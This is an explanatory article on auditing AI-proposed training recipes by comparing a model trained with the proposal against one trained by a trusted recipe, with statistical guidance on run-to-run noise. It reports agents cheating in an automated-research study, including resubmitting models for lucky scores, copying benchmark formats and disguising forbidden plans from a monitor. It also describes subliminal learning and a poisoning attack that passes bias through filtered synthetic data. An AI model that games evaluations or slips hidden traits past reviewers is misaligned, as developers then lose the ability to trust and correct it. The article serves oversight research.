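# Checking AI-Proposed Training by Comparing the Result with a Model Trained by a Trusted Recipe

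## What question does training with and without the AI's proposal answer?

Language models go through several rounds of training before public release, and AI systems have begun to design some of those rounds. One way to check such a design is to compare its result with that of a trusted recipe. Developers train one copy of a starting model with the AI's proposal and another copy without it, then look for differences between the results that nobody asked for.

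Suppose an AI system proposes a way to reduce sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Under the proposal, developers ask the model questions, follow each answer with a stock objection ("Are you sure?"), and have the same model write two continuations, one that stands by the answer and one that backs down. They then train the model to make the first continuation more likely than the second. The developers try this, and the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) goes up. They now know that the proposal did something they wanted, but not whether the model has also started to contradict users who are right, started to ignore reasonable requests, or picked up a habit unrelated to sycophancy.

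### Two models from one starting point

An AI-proposed recipe here means a dataset, a training procedure, or both, designed by an AI system. A trusted recipe is a way of training the same starting model that the proposing AI had no part in. The developers have other reasons to rely on it, such as having used it before. The AI-proposed recipe produces the candidate model, and the trusted recipe produces the reference model. The intended change is the difference the AI-proposed recipe is openly meant to make, in this case less sycophancy.

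Most of the training in question is fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. This slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank limits how complex that correction can be. When the resulting model reads a text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers, called activations. Developers can compare two models by what they write or by the activations they produce.

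A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and in training it determines things like the order of the examples. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model, so chance also accounts for some of the differences between the candidate and the reference.

The comparison shows which effects the AI's proposal has on a particular starting model that the trusted recipe does not. A benchmark can only detect effects that somebody thought of in advance, whereas this comparison lets developers start with a difference between the two trained models and then work out what it is. It does not reveal effects that both recipes have on the model.

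### Proposals of this kind already exist

The sycophancy remedy above comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship program. They built "automated alignment researchers", agents that run on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and set them to reduce ten failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, social bias and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any result, submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval, and then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-center chip. Across all runs, the agents proposed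 1,601 methods.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. For each benchmark it is

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of the untrained target model and the optimum is 1. A result of 0 means no change and 1 means perfection. The agents try to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, and that mean falls to zero if a method leaves any one of them at or below the baseline. By this measure the best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception and 96% for reward hacking, but only 26% for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report.

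A method also has to pass a capability check of 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can verify (IFEval). Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on Petri, an automated audit. In Petri, one language model writes conversations that might draw out the failure and grades the worst behavior in them from 1 to 10.

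Apart from the capability check, all of these tests measure the failure that the proposal was meant to fix. A method for reducing sycophancy is tested on sycophancy benchmarks, then on an unfamiliar sycophancy benchmark, then in a sycophancy audit. These scores might not change even if the method also made the model more likely to deceive or altered its political opinions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may harm capabilities they did not measure.

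Even the capability check allows sizable drops in scores. IFEval scores fell for the winning method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. The mathematics score fell by 10.0 points for the reward-hacking method. These methods passed because, with samples of this size, the check rejects a method only when the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

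Moreover, their baseline is the untrained model, so developers cannot tell from it whether the target models lost their ability to follow instructions because of the agents' particular ideas, or because half an hour of almost any fine-tuning would do that to models this small. A reference model given half an hour of ordinary training would help to distinguish these explanations.

A smaller experiment in the study came closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues scored all ten failures together and rejected any solution that significantly worsened one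 of them, made the model more aware of being under evaluation, or made it refuse more harmless requests. These checks were broader than before but still covered only a fixed list of problems. The experiment also produced roughly the pair of models that this kind of comparison needs, one trained on data designed by an AI and one trained by the developer's usual process. The two percentages rank the models on one audit but don't show how else they differ.

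The developers could perhaps mostly rely on the written description that comes with a proposal. A monitor that read the agents' working notes found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten cases, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reports as its best. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to evade detection. A more determined proposer would be harder to catch.

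### Why reading the data does not settle it

The obvious alternative is to inspect the proposed dataset. This takes little effort and will catch crude problems, but two lines of experiments show why it is not enough on its own.

Cloud and colleagues described the first effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers create a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) such as "You love cats." They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without that prompt, on the remaining sequences and ask it about its favorite animal.

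Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran this experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset. Someone reading all the examples from a teacher model that favored wolves would have seen only three-digit numbers. Before training on them, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the word "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, and in up to 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both.

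Comparing two trained models does show the effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained one student on numbers from a teacher with a trait prompt and another on numbers from the same model with a neutral prompt. The second student is in effect a reference model. They measured how the trait prompt shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifted each student's. In the first student, the two shifts became more aligned as training went on. In the second, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed at about 0.1. When they reversed the first student's shift along the direction it had learned, more than half of the trait behavior disappeared.

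The effect is also fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same system prompt in training and in testing. When Nief and colleagues tested it again with no system prompt, the figure dropped to 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's rate. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. It also works best when teacher and student are copies of the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad enough range of subjects. Still, the transfer can survive faithful paraphrase of the data, according to a survey of earlier results in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language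 Models* (2026).

These limits are less reassuring than one might hope for the recipes in the Anthropic study. Its monitor forbids data from the agent itself or from any larger model, which removes one possible teacher. But 74% of the methods use text that the target model itself generates. The sycophancy remedy has the target write continuations under contrasting system prompts, then trains a LoRA correction on them. This set-up closely resembles one in which a prompted teacher and a student start from the same weights, though the resemblance is not evidence that an unwanted trait got through.

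An AI might propose only a grader and no dataset, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and the grader scores them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge model with a hidden trait score a student's outputs. The trait reached the student through the scores alone, so there was no text from the judge to read. When they removed the difference in reward between judges with and without the trait, the transfer stopped. They detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but came from other data or another model, so this kind of transfer also seems limited to specific conditions.

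The second line of work studies data that is visibly flawed but has effects the flaw does not suggest. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming answers with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as teaching material. A reviewer therefore could not have predicted the result by counting security holes, because the framing mattered as much as the holes did.

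Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with better-matched controls. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, with three seeds each, and graded the models' answers to 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. On average, the subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

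Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, misalignment scores on the behavior tests were still zero, but a direction in the activations that they associate with toxic characters was already clearly more active. Comparing activations would therefore have given an earlier warning, at least to researchers who already knew which direction to check, as Wang and colleagues did.

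Because the controls share the subject matter, they separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of training on any advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same logic to activations. Its reference model is fine-tuned on benign data from the same field, so shifts caused only by the field cancel out.

*Position* (2026), a later paper that calls for stronger evidence in this area, reports that fine-tuning on odd but harmless tastes also led to some misaligned answers: 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological ones. If that holds up, even a dataset with nothing malicious in it can have this side effect. But such rates depend heavily on the few questions in the usual test, the choice of judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues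 (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They add that the usual test can count a loss of ability as misalignment. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates can behave badly in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the phenomenon is robust, using models trained on bad and good financial advice in turn. A single misalignment score would be a poor summary of what a recipe changed, even if the score were stable.

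Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined the two effects in a deliberate attack in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They first weakened a teacher's safety training with about 6,000 examples of reckless sports advice. Then they gave it a system prompt that stated a social stereotype as fact and had it write stories and code. A keyword filter and a language-model judge removed everything that referred, even indirectly, to the stereotyped group. Students trained on the remaining text showed more bias on BBQ, a test in which the correct answer to every ambiguous question is "unknown".

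The controls make this result useful here. For Llama-3.1-8B and the story data, the bias score rose by an average of 21.55 points across four stereotypes. It rose by 0.89 with stories from an ordinary teacher that had no stereotype prompt, and by 4.70 with stories from the weakened teacher without the prompt. Mathematics data transferred almost no bias, presumably because there is little freedom in how to write a worked solution.

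Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the contamination before training, using a statistical test of whether the model assigns a dataset a higher probability when given a sentence stating the suspected stereotype. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. These results are encouraging, but the tester has to name the bias first, so a developer who does not know what to suspect cannot use the test.

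### From software diffs to model diffing

The term "model diffing" is older than most of the methods it covers. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described it as a project of the team around Olah, a researcher who works on the internals of neural networks. Model diffing means systematically comparing models to find out how they differ in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger presents it as an aid to oversight, because whoever supervises a model's training could follow how the model changes along the way.

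The comparison with software came into use later. When someone changes a program, programmers usually read only the diff, a list of the lines that differ from the previous version. LessWrong's reference page *Model Diffing* credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularizing the term "model diffing" in its 2024 work on crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models with one shared set of concepts. The team hoped that one might review a model's safety by its changes since the last deployed version, just as "we review software in terms of incremental diffs".

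The analogy holds only in part. A software diff is complete, and a programmer can read it. Subtracting one model's weights from another's also gives a complete list of changes, but nobody can read a list of perhaps billions of small numbers. Researchers have to translate it into behavior or concepts, and any translation may leave something out. Anthropic's version also compares a new model with its predecessor, whereas training with and without a proposal produces two new models from the same starting model, which makes the proposal's own contribution easier to see.

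### Why there is no bit-for-bit verdict

Computer security has a check that looks very similar but gives a much stronger answer. A compiler turns human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. In 1984, Ken Thompson pointed out that a compiler can carry a hidden trap that plants a back door in other programs. The trap can also copy itself into the new compiler whenever someone compiles the compiler's own clean source code. Reading the source does not reveal the trap, because the trap is not in it. A dataset of innocent-looking numbers poses a similar problem.

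David A. Wheeler developed a defense, described most fully in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect, but its bytes will differ because the two compilers translate code differently. The tester then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. This second result should match the suspect bit for bit, because each should be the output of a compiler built from that source compiling the same source. If they match, the suspect corresponds to its source, provided that compilation is deterministic and the trusted compiler does not contain the same trap. The trusted compiler can be slow or old-fashioned, as long as it translates this source correctly.

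A trusted recipe plays a similar role in training, and it too need not be the best one available. But a mismatch in training is not suspicious in itself. Wheeler's two routes start from the same source code and should produce the same result, whereas the candidate and the reference come from different recipes. The developers want them to differ, because a candidate identical to the reference would lack the intended change. Variation between runs adds further differences. Training also has no equivalent of the second compilation, which removes the harmless differences and leaves only suspicious ones.

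Developers could try to reproduce the model's weights by repeating the AI's recipe with the same seed, software and hardware. A match would confirm that the recipe produced the model, but not that the recipe is harmless, because any hidden effect would be in both copies. To check for harm, they need to compare the model with a reference trained by a different recipe. They can then separate the differences promised in the proposal and those no larger than a change of seed would produce from any others, which somebody has to explain.

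## What should the new model be compared with, and over how many runs?

A difference between two models can come from anything that differed in their training. If the candidate trained for longer than the reference, learned from longer examples or started from another model, developers might mistake any effect of those differences for an effect of the AI's idea. They therefore want a reference that shares everything with the candidate except the part they are unsure about. They also need to know how much two models differ when their training differs only by chance.

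### Four possible references

| Reference | What a difference isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained starting model | Everything the AI-proposed recipe changed | The proposal's own ideas with the side effects of almost any fine-tuning |
| The developers' earlier recipe for the same goal | What would change if they switched to the proposal | Data, procedure, length of training, and how far each recipe gets toward the goal |
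| A matched substitute (same amount and form of data from a trusted source, same settings) | The content of the proposed data | Content with any difference in form that the match missed; effects of the shared procedure stay hidden |
| The proposal with one ingredient removed | What that ingredient adds to the rest | The ingredient's own effect with its interaction with the rest; flaws in the rest stay hidden |

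The starting model takes no extra work to produce, since the developers already have it. But as with the baseline that Chen and colleagues used, side effects of ordinary fine-tuning then look like effects of the proposal, and those side effects can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two widely used sets of general questions and answers, neither of which contained safety-related questions. Whichever dataset was used, both models then fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests. When Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, had an auditing model compare trained models with their untrained base, it also flagged 36% of the clean ones, mostly because it mistook ordinary post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into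 an assistant) for something planted.

The starting model is still useful as a third comparison. If the candidate fulfills more unsafe requests than the reference, the starting model's rate shows whether the proposed training raised the rate or the trusted recipe lowered it.

When developers are deciding whether to replace an earlier recipe for the same goal, that recipe is the natural comparison. But the two recipes may differ in several ways at once, including how well they work. Suppose the proposed recipe cuts sycophancy by 30 points and the earlier one by 10, and the model trained with the proposed recipe also contradicts more users who are right. Perhaps any recipe that cut sycophancy by 30 points would do the same. Developers can partly account for this by saving copies of both models during training and comparing copies that have cut sycophancy by the same amount.

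Two recipes with identical data could produce models that differ in misalignment because one stops training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, the kind of data that first revealed emergent misalignment, and saved copies of the open models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned, but later copies were.

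Schreiber and Goldstein's reference was a matched substitute, a twin of each model fine-tuned on secure code. Even that training lowers alignment scores somewhat, so they counted only the difference between the twins as emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues built an even closer match. They kept the questions in their datasets, replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written, and fine-tuned that same model on the result. It became far less harmful than it did with the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content or style of the original answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

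Matching the form of the data can be hard. Fraser and colleagues cut one of two datasets down so that both had 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, but one still contained more tokens. If developers train two models for the same number of passes over datasets of different sizes, the model with the larger dataset takes more training steps. They can hold the number of examples, tokens or steps fixed, but often not all three.

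*An Emergent Mirage* describes a mismatch in answer length that misled its researchers for a while. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. A developer who compares an AI's short examples with a trusted dataset of long ones could make the same mistake.

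Removing one part of the proposal makes sense when developers already suspect that part. In the sycophancy remedy, for example, they might leave out the contrasting system prompts and keep everything else. Comparing the two models would then isolate the effect of the system prompts, but it wouldn't test the parts that both models share.

### What makes a recipe trusted

Developers trust a recipe because the proposing AI was not involved in it, and because of where it came from and how earlier models trained with it have behaved. They may know who wrote the data, have read the training code, and have watched several models trained this way go through testing and public use.

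A trusted recipe can still be a bad one. The datasets that weakened safety in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues were ordinary, popular ones that many developers would have trusted. But developers can reasonably believe that such a recipe does not contain whatever the proposing AI may have put into its own.

Whether a recipe can be trusted therefore depends on which model is the proposer. If developers already use the proposing model to write examples or grade answers in their usual recipe, that recipe is no longer independent, and a flaw that reaches both models won't show up when they are compared. Developers would have to go back to an older version of the recipe or replace those parts. They should probably avoid close relatives of the proposer too, because subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model. Excluding all AI contributions would rule out many modern recipes,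 since synthetic text is now a common ingredient. An unrelated model that wrote part of the trusted data is a smaller concern than the proposer.

If developers doubt their reference model, they can train a second one with another trusted recipe that was developed independently. If the candidate differs from both references in the same way, the difference is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of one trusted recipe.

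### Crossing old and new data with old and new procedure

Many proposals change both the data and the training procedure. If developers compare only the full proposal with the full trusted recipe, they cannot tell which change is responsible for a difference. A two-by-two design separates them by adding the two mixed recipes:

| | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | A (the reference) | B |
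| **New data** | C | D (the candidate) |

Each letter stands for a model's score on some behavior. The effect of the new data is C − A under the old procedure and D − B under the new one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, (D − B) − (C − A). If it is zero, the data has the same effect under both procedures, and the effects of data and procedure add up.

With invented numbers for the sycophancy example, model A might wrongly contradict correct users in 10% of conversations, B in 12%, C in 11% and D in 25%. The new data adds one percentage point under the old procedure and 13 under the new one, so the interaction is 12 points. Neither the data nor the procedure looks troubling when the other parts are trusted, so developers who checked each in isolation would approve both and miss most of the problem.

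Interactions this large do occur. On their ten-point alignment scale, Schreiber and Goldstein found a gap of 2.38 points between GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code. When they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its default, the gap fell to 0.56, but the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. The harm came from the bad data combined with the default learning rate, not from the data alone.

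Some combinations need adaptation. For example, the sycophancy remedy needs pairs of continuations, but an older procedure may accept only single answers. Developers could train on only the continuations that stand by the answer, but then model C would not use quite the same data as D. If no sensible adaptation exists, they have to treat the data and procedure as a single unit.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a full two-by-two experiment, but they crossed data with the starting model instead of the procedure. Developers had originally fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on different collections of instructions. (Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.) The researchers trained each pretrained model separately on each collection, cutting the larger collection from 15 million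 examples to 350,000 to match the other. They used three seeds per combination and tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision because of how a question frames the options.

They then tested whether the models' bias scores grouped more naturally by starting model or by instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how well each member fits its group (higher is better), was 0.104 for grouping by starting model and 0.028 for grouping by data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. If the reference starts from a different pretrained model, the resulting differences could therefore easily outweigh those from the proposal.

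### A worked case: models with and without one kind of data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four models trained on different amounts of text about AI systems, which also differed in the kind of behavior it described. People designed the experiment, so it doesn't test an AI-proposed recipe, but language models wrote the added documents, and the design raises the same problems of interpretation.

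Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI (9.3% of the web documents) and replaced it with repeats of documents they kept. Two other models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices. The AIs behave badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

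The main test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. One question is whether an AI that designs its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

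| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model that read about misbehaving AIs is a better reference for the model with the aligned documents than the model that chose misaligned options 45% of the time. Comparing that 45% with the aligned-document model's 9% mixes the effect of the documents' message with the effects of their other features, such as their synthetic style and their resemblance to the test. For each article question, the model that read about misbehaving AIs saw an average of 2,780 documents about the scenario, and the aligned-document model saw 2,815. The main difference is which action the AI in the document chooses, so the gap between 51% and 9% is good evidence that the message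 matters. The textbook results suggest that the improvement extends beyond the rehearsed scenarios. It also lasted through post-training, which was the same for all four models. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the aligned-document model chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model with both the filter and the aligned documents, and it did about as well as the one trained with the documents alone. Testing an ingredient by removing it can therefore be misleading. Taking the filter out of the combined recipe would make almost no difference, because the documents already provide most of the benefit the filter could add. A developer might then conclude that the filter does nothing, although it lowers misaligned choices by 14 points when used by itself.

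The experiment also showed an unwanted drop in two test scores. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout scored 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it scored 55%, compared with 66%. The two models scored the same on following instructions. The added documents may have displaced useful data, though a version that received such documents only in the second stage of training lost just 2 points on the science questions, and Tice and colleagues point out that a reshuffled order of the data could have contributed.

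They could not check this, because they trained each model only once, and each run took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours. Their error bars cover variation across eight wordings of the test prompts, but not variation between training runs. With one run per recipe, a difference is within the usual 95% range of chance if it is smaller than about 2.8 times the standard deviation between runs. The drop from 45% to 9% would fall within that range only if the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe were 13 points or more, which seems unlikely. For the rise from 45% to 51%, a standard deviation of 2.2 points would be enough. That rise also did not appear on the textbook questions, so it is weak evidence that reading about misaligned AI does harm.

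### How much identical recipes differ

Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ from one another, and the size of these differences is called the noise floor. A difference between the candidate and the reference is only weak evidence about the proposal unless it is above the noise floor.

Measurements of safety behavior suggest that runs of the same recipe often vary enough to affect a comparison. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their fine-tuning runs with five seeds. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. For five models, a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points (arithmetic). Comparing one model from each of two recipes could therefore show a 9-point gap even if there were no real difference between the recipes.

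Changing the seed can determine whether an effect appears to exist. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each of their 12 open models with two seeds. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three others showed it with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). Itzhak and colleagues also found that some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although averages over three seeds were fairly stable.

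The largest of these studies shows that the noise floor also depends on what developers measure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used base models with a billion parameters from 25 pretraining data recipes, with three runs per recipe. They gave each base model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models. Each model then answered 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get around a refusal.

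Two models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training failed on nearly the same prompts. The correlation between their per-prompt rates of failing to refuse was 0.984 after correction for sampling noise, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. This is another strong reason to start the candidate and the reference from the same weights.

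However, the overall failure rate was less stable than the pattern across prompts. The seed of the safety training accounted for 19% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the data recipe for 49%. The most effective attack was even less stable. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a given model also worked best on its sibling in only 67% of pairs. If the most effective attack differs between the candidate and the reference, the difference may not come from the recipe, since a third of sibling pairs trained with the same recipe also differ in this way.

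Developers cannot avoid this noise by giving both models the same seed, because a seed does not put two different datasets into a comparable order and may not even reproduce the result of a single recipe. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. After safety training, the new models were barely more similar to the original and to each other than models with different pretraining seeds were, because the arithmetic on the chips is not perfectly repeatable. Fine-tuning is much shorter, so small deviations have less time to grow, but the experiment does not show how much noise remains.

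Testing adds a second kind of noise. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. The temperature setting controls how much randomness it uses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that verdicts on the same prompt flipped at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0.

More prompts and more answers reduce this second kind of noise, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose a model fulfills half of all unsafe requests. The standard error from testing is about 2.4 points with 440 independent prompts and 0.5 with 10,000. If training runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the total uncertainty about a recipe tested with one model falls only from 4.7 to 4.0 points (arithmetic). More testing makes that model's score more precise, but the model may still be unusual for its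 recipe.

Published error bars often include only the noise from testing. Domingues and colleagues studied 104 combinations of model and dataset with one training seed each, and they state that their uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Such a study can still show broad patterns across many models, but it doesn't reliably show whether one dataset is worse than another.

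### Setting a threshold by comparing references with each other

Developers can measure the noise floor by training several reference models with the trusted recipe and different seeds, then comparing these models with each other using the same prompts, judge and analysis they would use to compare the candidate with a reference. Because the recipe is the same, any differences are due to chance. If only 5% of the differences between references exceed a certain size, that size is a reasonable threshold for comparing one candidate with one reference.

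This works for any measure, including distances between activations that have no textbook formula for the expected noise. It also catches errors in the method. If a judge model reports striking differences between two references, it would report them between a candidate and a reference too. The weakness is the small number of comparisons. Three references make only 3 pairs, five make 10 and ten make 45, and because the pairs overlap, they contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

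For a simple score, developers can get further with standard statistics. Suppose runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what Fraser and colleagues saw in their most variable case. The following is arithmetic and assumes that both recipes vary equally and that scores follow a bell curve. When developers train n models with each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

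4 × √(2/n).

Three runs per recipe give a standard error of 3.3 points. To get a 95% threshold, developers multiply it by 2.78, because six models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The result is about 9 points, so a side effect of 6 points would usually go unnoticed. With ten runs per recipe, the standard error is 1.8, the multiplier is 2.10 and the threshold falls to about 3.8 points.

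If the developers already know the standard deviation from many earlier runs, they can use the ordinary multiplier of 1.96, which gives a threshold of 6.4 points with three runs per recipe. Records of how much the trusted recipe varies are therefore almost as useful as several extra runs. But an AI-proposed recipe may be less stable than the trusted one, and developers can't learn this from the trusted recipe's records, so they have to repeat the AI's recipe too. Unusually wide variation in its results is itself a finding.

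In a two-by-two design, developers need four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect of the data. With three runs in each of the four cells and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 2.3 points for the average effect and 4.6 for the interaction.

Developers can test the difference without assuming a bell curve by shuffling the labels. They divide all the models into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. Three runs per recipe give six models, which can be divided in 20 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves the size of the difference unchanged, so even if every candidate scores higher than every reference, the result can be no better than 2 in 20, or 10%, which misses the usual 5% level. Four runs per recipe allow 70 divisions and bring the best possible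 result down to about 3%.

A recipe that is harmless on average can still produce an unusual model, so developers who plan to release one particular model also need to check that model. They can compare it with the spread of the references. With ten references and the same standard deviation of 4 points, a single candidate has to differ from their average by about 9.5 points to stand out at the 95% level. A smaller problem in the released model could be real and still look like ordinary variation.

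### Many behaviors and many proposals

To find changes that nobody predicted, developers have to check many behaviors, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If they test 200 behaviors at the 5% level and the proposal has changed none of them, they should expect about ten false alarms. The actual number may be much higher or lower because behaviors are related. For example, a model that happens to refuse more often will stand out on every test that involves refusals.

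The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 200 behaviors, each is tested at 0.025% instead of 5%. In the example above, this raises the threshold from 9 points to about 40 with three runs per recipe, and from 3.8 to about 8 with ten (arithmetic). With so few runs, the correction would hide almost any side effect that developers care about.

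A more practical approach is to work in two stages. Developers first search widely with a lenient threshold, accepting that many results will be false alarms. They then write down the few differences that seem most important, train new candidates and new references with fresh seeds, and test only those differences. A difference that survived the first stage by chance has about a one in twenty chance of passing a second test at the 5% level. Testing the original models on new prompts would not be enough, because a model that was unusual the first time will still be unusual.

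Choosing test questions after seeing the answers causes a similar problem. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that the original study of emergent misalignment reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect appeared on both sets, but 20% is a poor estimate of how common it is.

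Selecting the best of many proposals also tends to inflate its score. Chen and colleagues trained every idea from their human researchers with three seeds, but the agents' winning score for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The researchers acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest would be about 10 points above their true average. Developers should retrain the winning recipe with new seeds before comparing it with the trusted one. Otherwise they will overestimate the intended change and may attribute side effects from one lucky run to the recipe.

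## What do comparisons of behavior find?

Developers can learn a good deal about a candidate and a reference by comparing what the two models write. The methods vary in how much developers have to know beforehand. In a fixed test, developers choose both the behavior to test for and the prompts. If a language model summarizes the differences between the answers, developers choose only the prompts, and an agent can write those too. Another method exaggerates the difference between the models until rare behavior becomes common enough to see.

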